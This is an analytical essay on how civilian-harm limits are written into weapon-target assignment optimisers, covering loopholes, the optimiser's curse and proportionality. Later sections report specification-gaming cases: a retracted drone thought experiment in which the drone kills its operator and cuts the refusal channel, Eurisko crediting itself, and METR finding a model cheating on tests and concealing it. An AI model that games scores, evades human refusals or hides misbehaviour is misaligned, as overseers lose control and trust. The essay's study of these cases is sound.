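A rule about an air corridor is easy to turn into a constraint because a shot either crosses the corridor or it doesn't. A limit on civilian harm is harder because someone has to choose a unit of harm, decide whether the limit applies to each strike or to the whole operation, and decide whether a valuable enough target can justify exceeding it. Different answers give different formulas, and an optimiser can satisfy any of them with a plan that the people who wrote the limit would reject.

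### Collateral damage in published models

The military calls unintended harm to civilians and their property collateral damage, and many assignment models have no term for it. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced algorithms minimise collateral damage through better allocation and greater precision, but their objective contains only surviving value and the cost of weapons. The aims they list from earlier work are destruction, overall damage probability, protection of assets and cost. Fewer or better-aimed weapons may well hurt fewer people, but in a model of this kind, two plans with the same surviving value and cost are equally good even if one hits a crowded market.

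The same is true of the model that *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses to test a fast solver. The model minimises the targets' chances of survival and the number of weapons used, and its constraints are on radars and launchers.

Another approach is to calculate the harm after the assignment is fixed. *Quick Collateral Damage Estimation Based on Weapons Assigned to Targets* (Bogdanowicz and Patel, 2015) estimates the probability that a finished assignment will destroy a given number of friendly or neutral entities, based on the weapons' lethality and everyone's location. An officer can reject a plan because of this estimate, but the solver doesn't use it to choose assignments, so the next plan may be just as harmful.

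Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel (2016), in *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage*, include harm in the optimisation. Their algorithm treats the desired effect on each target as a requirement and looks for an assignment that achieves those effects with the least overkill and collateral damage. If every assignment that achieves the effects would kill many civilians, the least harmful one is still the optimal plan.

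Dillenburger's US Air Force dissertation, *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (2012), sets out several encodings. It treats a planned airstrike as a problem with two objectives, the effect on the target and the risk to whatever is nearby. Goal programming sets a desired level for each objective and minimises the shortfalls. A weighted sum combines the two using fixed weights. A multi-objective formulation leaves the weights open and computes the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which lowering the risk would also reduce the effect. Dillenburger finds that different guidelines and damage functions significantly change the location of the best aimpoint.

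Whoever sets the limit must also choose how to measure harm. Dillenburger describes an official tool for supply airdrops, in which bundles weighing thousands of pounds have damaged buildings and, in extreme cases, killed people. The tool scored each nearby object by its size and its distance from the intended landing point. A lake therefore counted for as much as an occupied building of the same size in the same place, and an optimiser using that score would have treated hitting either one as equally bad. A later tool by a researcher named Cammarano let planners give the building a higher weight.

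### One list of strikes and four limits

Suppose an attacker has 22 targets and enough munitions to strike each once. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every strike succeeds. One unit of harm might stand for one expected civilian death.

| Target | Number on the list | Value of each | Expected harm from striking each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 | 50 | 20 |
| Depot | 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Vehicle | 20 | 8 | 4.9 |

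Without a limit, the best plan strikes every target. The staff can write a limit as a penalty for harm, as a cap on each engagement (here, each strike), as a cap on the total, or as both caps. The solver picks the following plans.

| Limit | Strikes in the best plan | Value removed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 22 | 240 | 128 |
| Price of 2 per unit of harm | Headquarters and depot | 80 | 30 |
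| Cap of 5 per engagement | Twenty vehicles | 160 | 98 |
| Total cap of 20 | Headquarters | 50 | 20 |
| Both caps | Four vehicles | 32 | 19.6 |

With a penalty of 2 per unit of harm, the objective becomes target value minus twice the harm. The depot is worth 30 and its 10 units of harm subtract 20, so striking it still gains 10. The formula allows up to 15 units of harm for a target worth 30. Striking the headquarters also gains 10, but striking a vehicle loses 1.8, so the best plan leaves the vehicles out. Total harm is then 30, compared with 128 under no limit, but the formula doesn't cap it at that level. If an analyst raises the value of a vehicle from 8 to 10 and keeps the penalty at 2, each vehicle strike gains 0.2, the best plan again includes all 22 targets, and the harm returns to 128.

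A cap of 5 per engagement rules out the headquarters and the depot, however valuable they are. It also allows every vehicle at 4.9, and twenty such engagements add up to 98, though an inspector who checked them one at a time would find no violation.

If the only limit is a total cap of 20, one engagement may use the whole allowance. The highest-value option is the headquarters alone, worth 50, compared with 46 for the best combination without it (the depot and two vehicles). All 20 units of harm therefore fall in one place at one time.

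Using both caps rules out twenty strikes on vehicles, which would break the total cap, and the strike on the headquarters, which would break the cap per engagement. The best remaining plan hits four vehicles. Total harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike, and both can rise in a real campaign. Dillenburger cites 116 Afghan civilians killed in 13 bombings in 2006 and 321 killed in 22 bombings in 2007. The number of bombings rose by about two thirds, and the deaths per bombing rose from about 9 to about 15.

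Some gaps remain even then. The four vehicles could all be in the same village, because neither cap accounts for location. If the total applies to each day, the allowance resets at midnight. Each 4.9 is also only an estimate. If each strike actually causes 8 units of harm, the four strikes cause 32, but the solver still calculates 19.6 and treats the plan as within both caps.

### Why the best plan ends up at a limit

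A staff officer ordered to keep each strike below 5 would probably realise that 98 deaths in an afternoon are not what the commander had in mind, because the officer knows why the commander set the limit. The solver is given the limit only as an inequality, and it ranks every assignment that satisfies the inequality by the objective alone. A plan that also respects the purpose of the limit usually scores worse, because it gives up targets.

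For the same reason, the best plan tends to be right at a limit. As long as allowing more harm yields more target value, a plan that leaves much of the allowance unused can be improved by adding a strike. Operations researchers call a constraint active, or binding, when the solution is at the limit it sets. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how often this happens when software has learned a constraint from data. In two of their test problems, the learned constraint was active, to within a millionth, at 64 and 70 percent of the decisions the optimiser returned. Their problems come from engineering rather than war, but the constraints are active for the same reason.

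A loophole that completely avoids a limit recovers all the value the limit had ruled out. Under both caps, the best plan is worth 32. Without the cap per engagement it would be worth 50, and without the total cap it would be worth 160, so a loophole in the total cap could add the most value. If the total resets each day and the solver may plan five days ahead, the plan can strike four vehicles a day, which restores the full 160 in value and the full 98 units of harm. A loophole in the cap per engagement adds less. If the software lets a planner enter the attack on the depot as two engagements with 5 units of harm each, both caps permit striking the depot and two vehicles on a single day, for a gain of 14. In either case the solver will choose the higher-scoring plan, although nobody has changed a limit.

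A better solver does not help here. People comparing a few plans by hand may never come across the one that meets the wording of a limit but not its purpose, whereas an exact method is certain to find it if it has the best score. As solvers get faster and their optimality gaps shrink, the constraints therefore have to be written more carefully.

### Prices and hard limits

A cap does not distinguish between levels of harm below it. Under a cap of 5, a target worth 8.1 ranks above one worth 8, even if striking the first causes 4.9 units of harm and striking the second causes none. A penalty for each unit of harm would reverse that ranking, but it does not guarantee a maximum level of harm.

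Designers can combine these limits. With both caps and a penalty of 1, the best plan still strikes four vehicles, each for a net gain of 3.1. With both caps and a penalty of 2, every permitted strike has a negative score, so the best plan is to strike nothing. The display then has to be able to show "no strike" as an option, because software that always shows its three highest-scoring strikes would hide that result.

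A more thorough change is to rewrite the objective. Dillenburger quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in Afghanistan in 2009, as saying that success would be measured by how well the population was shielded from violence, not by the number of enemy killed. In the model, protecting civilians would then add value to the objective directly, instead of limiting how the force gains value from something else.

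Hard limits can also conflict, so that no assignment satisfies all of them. Evolutionary algorithms, which breed and compare many candidate plans, often start from plans that break some constraint, so they need a rule for ranking such plans. Huang and colleagues' rule adds up the amounts by which a plan exceeds its constraints and prefers the plan with the smaller sum. The objective matters only if the sums are equal. This is a sensible way to guide a search, but it counts one unit over a harm limit the same as one unit over a launcher limit, unless someone has rescaled them. Some of the methods that Huang and colleagues review also relax the constraints deliberately in the early stages, to explore more widely. In their timed tests, Huang and colleagues stopped every method at ten seconds and took the plans it had at that moment. Anyone who put a harm limit into such a search would need to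 check separately that the displayed plan satisfies it.

Adding hard limits can also slow a solver down greatly. In *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Shin, Lee and Choi (2019) wanted to prevent a defender's missiles from colliding or homing in on one another. They simulated the flight paths beforehand, listed every pair of assignments that would interfere, and added the constraint xₐ + x_b ≤ 1 for each pair, which permits either assignment but not both. The same kind of constraint could express some rules about civilians, such as a rule against carrying out two strikes that would each leave a hospital with one open road but together would leave it with none.

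With six targets, Shin and colleagues found 16,243 pairs in which one missile's seeker might lock on to another missile, about half of all the pairs. The constraints worsened the objective from 3 to 5 with six targets and from 11 to 14 with twelve (lower is better). Solving time rose from 0.1 seconds to three hours with six targets, and from 2.4 seconds to more than eight hours with twelve. The solver found its six-target plan in under 100 seconds and spent most of the three hours proving it was optimal. A designer with a deadline could give up the proof and keep the constraints. Dropping the constraints would save more time and improve the objective value, but the plan would no longer guard against seekers locking on to other missiles.

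### The optimiser's curse

Even a well-written limit applies only to estimated harm. When someone ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the best, the estimate for that option tends to be too favourable, even if the estimates are right on average across all the options (Smith and Winkler, 2006, *The Optimizer's Curse*).

Suppose every option on a list truly carries 10 units of harm and the cap is 6, so none should pass. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average and their errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2. An option then passes only if its estimate is at least 4 units, or two standard deviations, too low. The chance of that is about 2.3 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n options passes is 1 − 0.977ⁿ.

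| Options examined | Chance that at least one passes | Average of the lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 8.3 |
| 10 | 21% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 90% | 5.0 |

The options that pass have an average estimate of about 5.3, so with a hundred options on the list, the officer will probably see at least one whose estimated harm is well under the cap but whose true harm is 10, even if nobody cheats. The same thing happens with a single target if analysts estimate its harm ten times with independent errors and keep the lowest figure.

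The example is harsh because every option is equally bad. When the options differ in true value, the one that looks best is more often the best. In Smith and Winkler's standard case of three options with equal true values, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. In their 2007 correction, the shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than its first readers would have thought.

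The least realistic assumption is that the errors are independent. Analysts may use the same out-of-date population map for every target, or the same wrong guess about how many people are at home at night. Correlation between errors makes a false pass less likely but harder to notice. If all the options share a single error, the chance that any of them passes remains 2.3 percent, whether there are three options or a hundred. But when that error occurs, all of them pass together, and an officer who compares them will be reassured to find that they agree. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of a hundred options passes is a little under 40 percent.

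The curse's effect outside textbook cases is difficult to measure because nobody learns what the rejected options would have done. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, developed a statistical method for this situation and applied it to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. They attribute only about 24 percent of the $2.77 billion in cost overruns to systematically low estimates, and the rest to selection, meaning the tendency to choose alternatives whose costs had been underestimated. The split depends on their model of the unobserved costs, and may differ for airstrikes. Still, low estimates of either construction cost or civilian harm make an option more likely to be chosen, and the result suggests that training or penalising the estimators would remove only a small part of the problem.

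### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to require the estimate to fall below the cap by a safety margin, which has to grow with the number of options. Suppose the staff will accept a 5 percent chance that at least one option with true harm above 6 passes, even if all the options lie just above 6. With the same independent errors, they need the following margins.

| Options examined | Margin needed | Highest estimate that may pass |
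|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | None |

With a hundred options, an estimate would have to be below zero to pass, so the margin rules out every strike, including those that would harm nobody. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 2, the margin would be only 1.6. A commander who wants many options therefore benefits greatly from more precise estimates.

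Testing a margin on typical cases can be misleading. In experiments by Thind and colleagues, a margin that covered about 90 percent of randomly chosen points covered as few as 17 percent of the points the optimiser chose. They also prove that high coverage of random points does not guarantee any level of coverage of the chosen points. In a version of their example, a plan consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rule is that their sum may not exceed 1. The learned model omits the first number and requires only that the second be at most 1. A margin of 0.9 lowers that limit to 0.1. This covers 90 percent of random plans, because the first number is below 0.9 nine times out of ten. But if the objective rewards large values of both numbers, the optimiser always returns 1 and 0.1, which break the rule because their sum is 1.1.

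As a remedy, Thind and colleagues propose running the optimiser on a sample of problems, checking the plans it returns against the true constraint, and adjusting the margin until few enough of the plans fail. In their tests, every margin certified this way stayed within its target on new problems. The method requires a way to check the sample plans against the true constraint. An engineer can do this with a simulator of a water network, but an air force would need either a trusted simulation of civilian harm or thorough investigations after strikes. The guarantee also assumes that future problems resemble the sample, and that assumption could fail in a new city or against a new enemy tactic.

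A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding the cap rather than the average harm. Suppose one strike always causes 4.9 units of harm, while another has a 90 percent chance of causing none and a 10 percent chance of causing 49. Both average 4.9 units, so both pass a cap of 5 on average harm. A rule that allows at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5 units rejects the second strike. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) reports the same pattern in medical treatment and equipment maintenance. Several strategies whose average cost was within the budget had more than a 20 percent chance of exceeding it.

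A chance constraint on each strike doesn't limit the combined risk of many strikes. Twenty independent strikes, each with a 5 percent chance of exceeding the cap, have a 64 percent chance of at least one excess. The twenty-vehicle example has the same loophole, with deaths instead of probabilities. Kim and Jang prove that the risk of exceeding a cumulative budget can't be split into separate limits for each stage, so their method scores each sequence of actions as a whole. This restricts it to choosing from a finite list of complete plans. A chance constraint also doesn't limit how far a strike exceeds the cap. A 5 percent limit allows a strike with a 4 percent chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none. A limit on the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes, known as conditional value at risk, would rule out that strike because the average is 96 deaths. Both kinds of limit depend on estimates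 of rare outcomes, for which there is the least data.

Robust optimisation requires a plan to satisfy the limit for every error within a stated range. If the true harm could be up to 50 percent above each estimate, striking a vehicle with an estimate of 4.9 might cause 7.35. Under the cap of 5 per engagement, the robust plan then strikes none of the 22 targets. Distributionally robust methods apply the same idea to probabilities, protecting against every distribution close to the one in the data. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives the optimiser's curse as a reason for such methods. Some pessimism seems unavoidable, since *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) shows that the forecast must overestimate the cost if the chance of the cost exceeding it is to shrink exponentially as data accumulate. Someone also has to choose the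 range of errors. A wide range forbids some useful and harmless strikes, while with a narrow one the optimiser can still pick a target whose error lies outside it.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose that true harm varies between targets around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 2, and that estimation errors have the same standard deviation. The estimate and the prior expectation then get equal weight, so an estimate of 6 becomes 8. An option meets the cap of 6 after this adjustment only if its raw estimate is 2 or lower, and at 2 its true harm still has an even chance of exceeding the cap. If true harm is 10 for every target, as in the example of the curse, the adjustment moves every estimate to 10 and no option meets the cap.

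*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this solution "rather straightforward". The algebra is simple, but the adjustment depends on how much true harm varies between targets. If its standard deviation is 4 instead of 2, the estimate of 6 becomes 6.8 instead of 8. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes hierarchical models as common to Smith and Winkler's article and the statistician's own article of a year later. These models can estimate the spread from the group of options, but the options must belong together. Adjusting a strike in open desert towards the average for a city would make it look more dangerous than it is, and adjusting a strike on a crowded market towards the average for a desert would make it look safer.

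A fresh, independent estimate of the chosen option removes the advantage it had from being selected. In the example with a hundred options, an option that passed by luck has only a 2.3 percent chance of passing again. The second check therefore cuts the chance of accepting a false pass as the top-ranked option from 90 percent to about 2 percent. If the staff keep checking down the list until an option passes or the list runs out, the chance that a false pass gets through rises to about 5 percent. When there is time for it, this remedy may give the most benefit for the effort. The second estimate must use different data, however, because a shared population map would reproduce the original error.

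Software can also show which limits are binding and how much each one reduces the value removed. For the plan of four vehicles, the display might show that total harm is at 19.6 out of 20 and that a cap of 10 per engagement would add 14 to the value removed, because the plan could then include the depot. A total so close to the limit gives an officer good reason to check the estimates and ask whether the plan meets the limit's purpose. But a commander under pressure who sees the gain from relaxing a limit might decide to relax it.

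### Whether proportionality can be a number

These remedies work only if a number can express the limit. Proportionality, a rule in the law of armed conflict, prohibits attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, but it sets no figure for what counts as excessive. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) includes proportionality among the qualitative judgements that a programmer would have to build into a machine, and reports the view that technology cannot make these judgements and is unlikely to be able to soon.

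US military doctrine nevertheless includes a number, the Non-combatant Casualty Value. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts, uses it to set thresholds for acceptable civilian harm. Such a threshold caps the harm allowed per engagement, which matches the legal rule poorly because it leaves out the military advantage. Under that rule, one expected death may be excessive for a minor target, even though a larger number may be lawful for a very important one.

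Of the four limits, the penalty on harm comes closest to a test of proportionality, because it compares harm with the target's value. With a penalty of 2, a strike is acceptable if the target is worth at least twice the harm. The depot (value 30, twice the harm 20) and the headquarters (50 and 40) pass, and each vehicle (8 and 9.8) fails. The plan permitted by both caps therefore consists entirely of strikes that fail this test, and the caps exclude the only two that pass. Limits on the amount of harm can supplement a test of proportionality, but meeting them does not show that a strike is proportionate.

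A penalty for civilian harm assumes a rate of exchange between target value and human lives, and critics can reasonably ask why it was set at 2. Lives and military advantage have no common unit. Target values are also a doubtful measure of advantage, because they come from threat evaluation or a planner's priorities, and raising them by a quarter would make every vehicle pass. Advantage also does not simply add up across targets. Destroying two of three bridges may achieve very little if the enemy can cross by the third, but the formula still counts the full value of both.

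Defenders of explicit limits can reply that commanders trade civilian lives against military advantage whether or not anyone writes down the rate. A written limit is applied the same way every time the inputs are the same. Lawyers can challenge it before anyone uses it, and investigators can later find out which setting let a strike through. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on moral responsibility in teams of humans and machines, discusses a kind of collateral damage that stems from rules, procedures and training, and that organisations wrongly treat as accidental. If much of the harm is of this kind, people can hold an organisation to account for a parameter they can see. But the same work warns that parameters in the software can make killing civilians more acceptable as a military necessity. A number on a screen may also encourage people to treat the limit as an allowance to be used up.

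The reply is convincing about consistency but less so about audit. A log of twenty strikes at 4.9 shows twenty cases of compliance, and a reader will see the total of 98 only by adding them up. Auditors also need to compare the estimates with what happened, which they can do only for targets the force struck. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö warn that people who analyse only the chosen options tend to blame the estimating method for errors that selection caused. Useful records would therefore include the options the system rejected and how many it examined.

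A number can also be used only to decide who must review a strike. An officer on duty may approve a strike below the threshold, but a senior commander must decide on one above it, with legal advice. Being below the threshold does not make the harm proportionate, so the officer still has to judge that, although a busy headquarters could easily come to treat "below the threshold" as the judgement itself.

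## Recorded cases of rules met in letter only

The example of twenty strikes at 4.9 units of harm each is invented. It shows that a plan can satisfy a limit while defeating its purpose, but not that any software has produced such a plan. Evidence on that point comes from a wargame of the early 1980s and from recent tests of AI models. The most famous story on the subject is about a military drone that killed its operator, which never happened.

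### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

In Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame from the science-fiction series Traveller, each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered the American championships of 1981 and 1982 with fleets he had developed with his program Eurisko. He won both, although nobody on the project had played the game or seen it played before the first tournament.

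Lenat describes in *EURISKO* (1983) how he entered 146 concepts by hand, such as armour and agility, and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships as a starting point. Eurisko changed the fleet, discarded any version that broke the rules, and simulated battles between the rest. After each battle it compared the two fleets and formulated design rules that would have favoured the winner, such as a preference for more armour. Those rules guided the next changes. Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

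Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty agile ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and only 5 of the opponent's, but the opponent ran out of ships first, while Eurisko still had more than forty. The strategy was unusual, but buying many cheap ships is a fair way to use a fixed budget.

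Other features of the fleet depended on quirks in the rules. When a shot hit the crew, the rules cut the number of people on board to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The game also assigned damage in a somewhat unrealistic way, so most of the ships carried a single laser that was no use in combat but could absorb hits.

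The most powerful quirk was in the repair rules, which let a player withdraw and repair damaged ships while another ship held the front line. In one simulated battle, a lifeboat survived round after round because it was too small and agile to hit. A fleet with one such boat could therefore restart any battle it was losing. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the 1981 final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

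The game's designers had built a detailed linear programming model to find the best fleet, and its results convinced them that about twenty huge ships were optimal. Lenat doesn't say why the model missed the better fleets, but one possible reason is that a linear model can't represent the crew rule accurately. It gives each extra crew member the same value. Under the actual rule, a hit on a crew of 100 leaves 10 survivors, while a hit on a crew of 101 leaves 100, so adding one person results in 90 more survivors.

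For 1982, the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable boat almost useless. But the new rules had their own quirks, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told him that a week would have been too short in 1981, but that some of what the program had learned still applied, such as that the best designs were usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. By Lenat's account, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, and he stopped competing. Two tournaments are not much evidence, but they are consistent with how harm limits work. Closing one loophole moves the next-best plan to the top of the list, and that plan may rely on another loophole.

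It is hard to say how much of this the program did. Lenat gives himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent. Each morning he read through the night's results, deleted design rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He says that Eurisko found all the loopholes and that he saw the value of some of them. A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40 percent is too generous to the program, because Lenat was trying to promote it.

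Nearly all the details come from Lenat, including many in Johnson's article, which draws on an interview with him. Pete, a player who tried to reconstruct the tournaments about 35 years later, found conflicting accounts of whether special rules applied beyond the published ones. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a person and a program searching together can find loopholes that experienced players have missed, but weaker evidence that a program will do so alone.

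Lenat also had no objection to the loopholes, because he wanted to win and the fleets served that aim while defeating the organisers' purpose. Johnson describes a smaller episode in which the program worked against Lenat. Eurisko kept a worth score for each of its rules of thumb, and Lenat noticed that the score of one new rule kept rising. The rule did nothing useful. It found the highest-scoring concepts and entered its own name as their creator.

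### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone test at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He later said he had misspoken and that the test was a thought experiment that was never run. Robinson and Bridgewater recount the scenario in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's report. In it, a drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Because the operator sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, it killed the operator. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

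Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* presented this as a real test, and the story spread widely on social media. On 2 June the society added a correction to its report, in which Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run it. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023). Reuters' *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical, Air Force* (2023) found that people kept sharing it.

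The correction leaves some questions open. Hamilton originally said "We were training it in simulation", so it was reasonable for reporters to take him literally. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) notes that outsiders cannot verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners have run, and that nobody has said where the thought experiment came from. But there is no evidence that the event occurred, because the only source of the claim has been withdrawn.

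The story still shows how a badly chosen score can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose there are ten missile sites, the operator would forbid attacks on three, and the drone may fire unless it hears a "no". Suppose also that the drone attacks the operator or the tower before any decision arrives. The results below use invented scores.

| What the drone does | One point per site | One point per site, minus 100 for killing the operator | One point per site that the operator approves |
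|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kills the operator | 10 | −90 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The penalty in the middle column removes one of the two ways to avoid the operator's refusals. In the last column, the drone earns nothing when the operator is silent, so it gains nothing by cutting the operator off. It could still gain by exaggerating the danger of the three forbidden sites so that the operator approves them.

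The story also depends on an odd safeguard that requires permission to fire at a missile site but not at anything else. If a refusal had not physically prevented the drone from firing at the site, the drone could have ignored the operator and would have had no reason to attack anyone. If every shot had needed permission, it could not have fired at the operator. A designer could learn from this that a check on listed targets does not cover shots at anything off the list.

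The author of a thought experiment decides what the drone does, so Hamilton's story is not evidence of how likely a real drone would be to attack its operator. Hamilton said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible, and he may be right. For a drone to learn this behavior in real training, the simulation would have to include the operator as something the drone could hit. The drone would also have to hit the operator and score better afterwards, often enough for the training to reinforce it.

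### Models that learn from a score

The training in Hamilton's story resembles reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, is scored on the results, and adjusts to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the objective as written but defeats its purpose. Some of the clearest recent figures on this come from coding tests.

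METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. From the results, METR estimates a 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

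METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of setup. METR's estimate depends heavily on how it scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
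|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a long horizon. Counting those attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

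The results have other limits. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It also tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to its training, so reward is a likely but unproven cause. OpenAI reviewed and approved the post under a nondisclosure agreement, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, but said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in recorded violations can therefore mean either that a system has improved or that monitoring no longer catches the violations. Such problems can also affect systems outside a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into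 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Fixed models and learned agents

A weapon-target solver can only set each xᵢⱼ to 0 or 1, so it cannot attack the operator, lower an estimate of harm or delete a constraint. It can exploit a loophole only by choosing a plan that the constraints permit, such as the twenty strikes at 4.9 units each. Eurisko's tournament fleets exploited loopholes of the same type. The program discarded illegal fleets before simulating them, so the winning designs complied with the rulebook, and a referee could have checked them line by line.

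A learned agent with access to a computer can do whatever that access allows, which may be much more than its designers expected. The permissions it needs to write a program may also let it read the file that contains the answers. Instructions and penalties make this less likely but not impossible. The problem is older than modern machine learning. Eurisko's rules could alter the records that the program used to rate them, and one rule gave itself credit this way. A weapon-target solver, by contrast, cannot alter the target values that someone has entered.

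If a solver returns a plan that exploits a gap in a constraint, someone can rewrite the constraint to exclude that plan and run the solver again, and a correct solver can't return it. With an agent, the designers also need to block its access to the scoring software, the logs and the channel that carries a person's refusal.

The range of actions open to a system is what matters, and learning by itself does not widen it. The language model that Autenrieb and Ostermann put in place of a solver could assign interceptors only by returning a list of target numbers. It could return a bad list but could not fire at anything outside the numbered targets. If developers let such a model edit target values, query databases or send messages to crews, each permission would add actions that no constraint on xᵢⱼ covers.

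### How far the evidence reaches

Eurisko had a complete rulebook and could lose thousands of simulated battles without consequence. Fielded software cannot practise on thousands of real engagements, so developers would have to train or tune it in a simulator. It might then exploit errors in the simulator, as Eurisko exploited the rule about crews. Such tricks work in a tournament because the rulebook decides who wins, but a plan that relies on a simulator error could fail in a real engagement, where missiles do not follow the simulator's rules.

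The coding tests are also a poor guide to how often fielded software would meet a limit in letter only. METR's agent could take many steps on a computer and could sometimes access hidden tests or answers. Software that only ranks assignments may have no such access. Nobody can convert 11.3 or 270 hours into a probability that this software will violate the intent of a harm limit.

The danger of combining a thorough search with a badly written limit does carry over. The Eurisko case also shows that the people who wrote the rules may not have noticed a loophole, even after building a model to look for the best plan.

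None of these cases involves fielded weapon-assignment software, so they cannot show whether such software has ever met a limit in letter only. Secrecy would make that hard to establish, and so would logs in which every entry complies with the limit. Invalid plans, which occurred in the US Air Force's DASH experiments, are easier to count because they break a stated condition. To detect a limit met in letter only, an investigator would need to compare the commander's original order with the constraints the programmers wrote.

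## The DASH experiments: producing and checking options

In September 2020, the US Army fired at targets in the Arizona desert with weapons recommended by a computer program called FIRESTORM. The trials were part of Project Convergence, a series of demonstrations of how the Army hopes to fight in the future. In one engagement described by C4ISRNET, satellites photographed the area, a program called Prometheus found targets in the images, and a digital map showed the targets to operators. FIRESTORM recommended a long-range cannon based on the terrain, the available weapons, the distances and the other threats. The operators approved the choice, and the cannon fired at a target 40 kilometres away. FIRESTORM also kept several weapons from needlessly firing at the same target, which operators would otherwise have had to sort out by telephone.

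In Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill*, Brigadier General Ross Coffman, the Army's director of ground vehicle modernisation, explains that a person had to confirm that a detected object was an enemy or a threat before anyone fired. The software could also turn a vehicle's gun towards the target, but the gunner had to look through the sights and pull the trigger. Artillery crews never see what they fire at, so the earlier confirmation mattered more for them. Army officials claimed that the time from collecting sensor data to ordering a shot had fallen from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. However, Prometheus was still becoming more accurate, and in some engagements operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found, which would be hard to do in 20 seconds.

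### From a situation to a list of options

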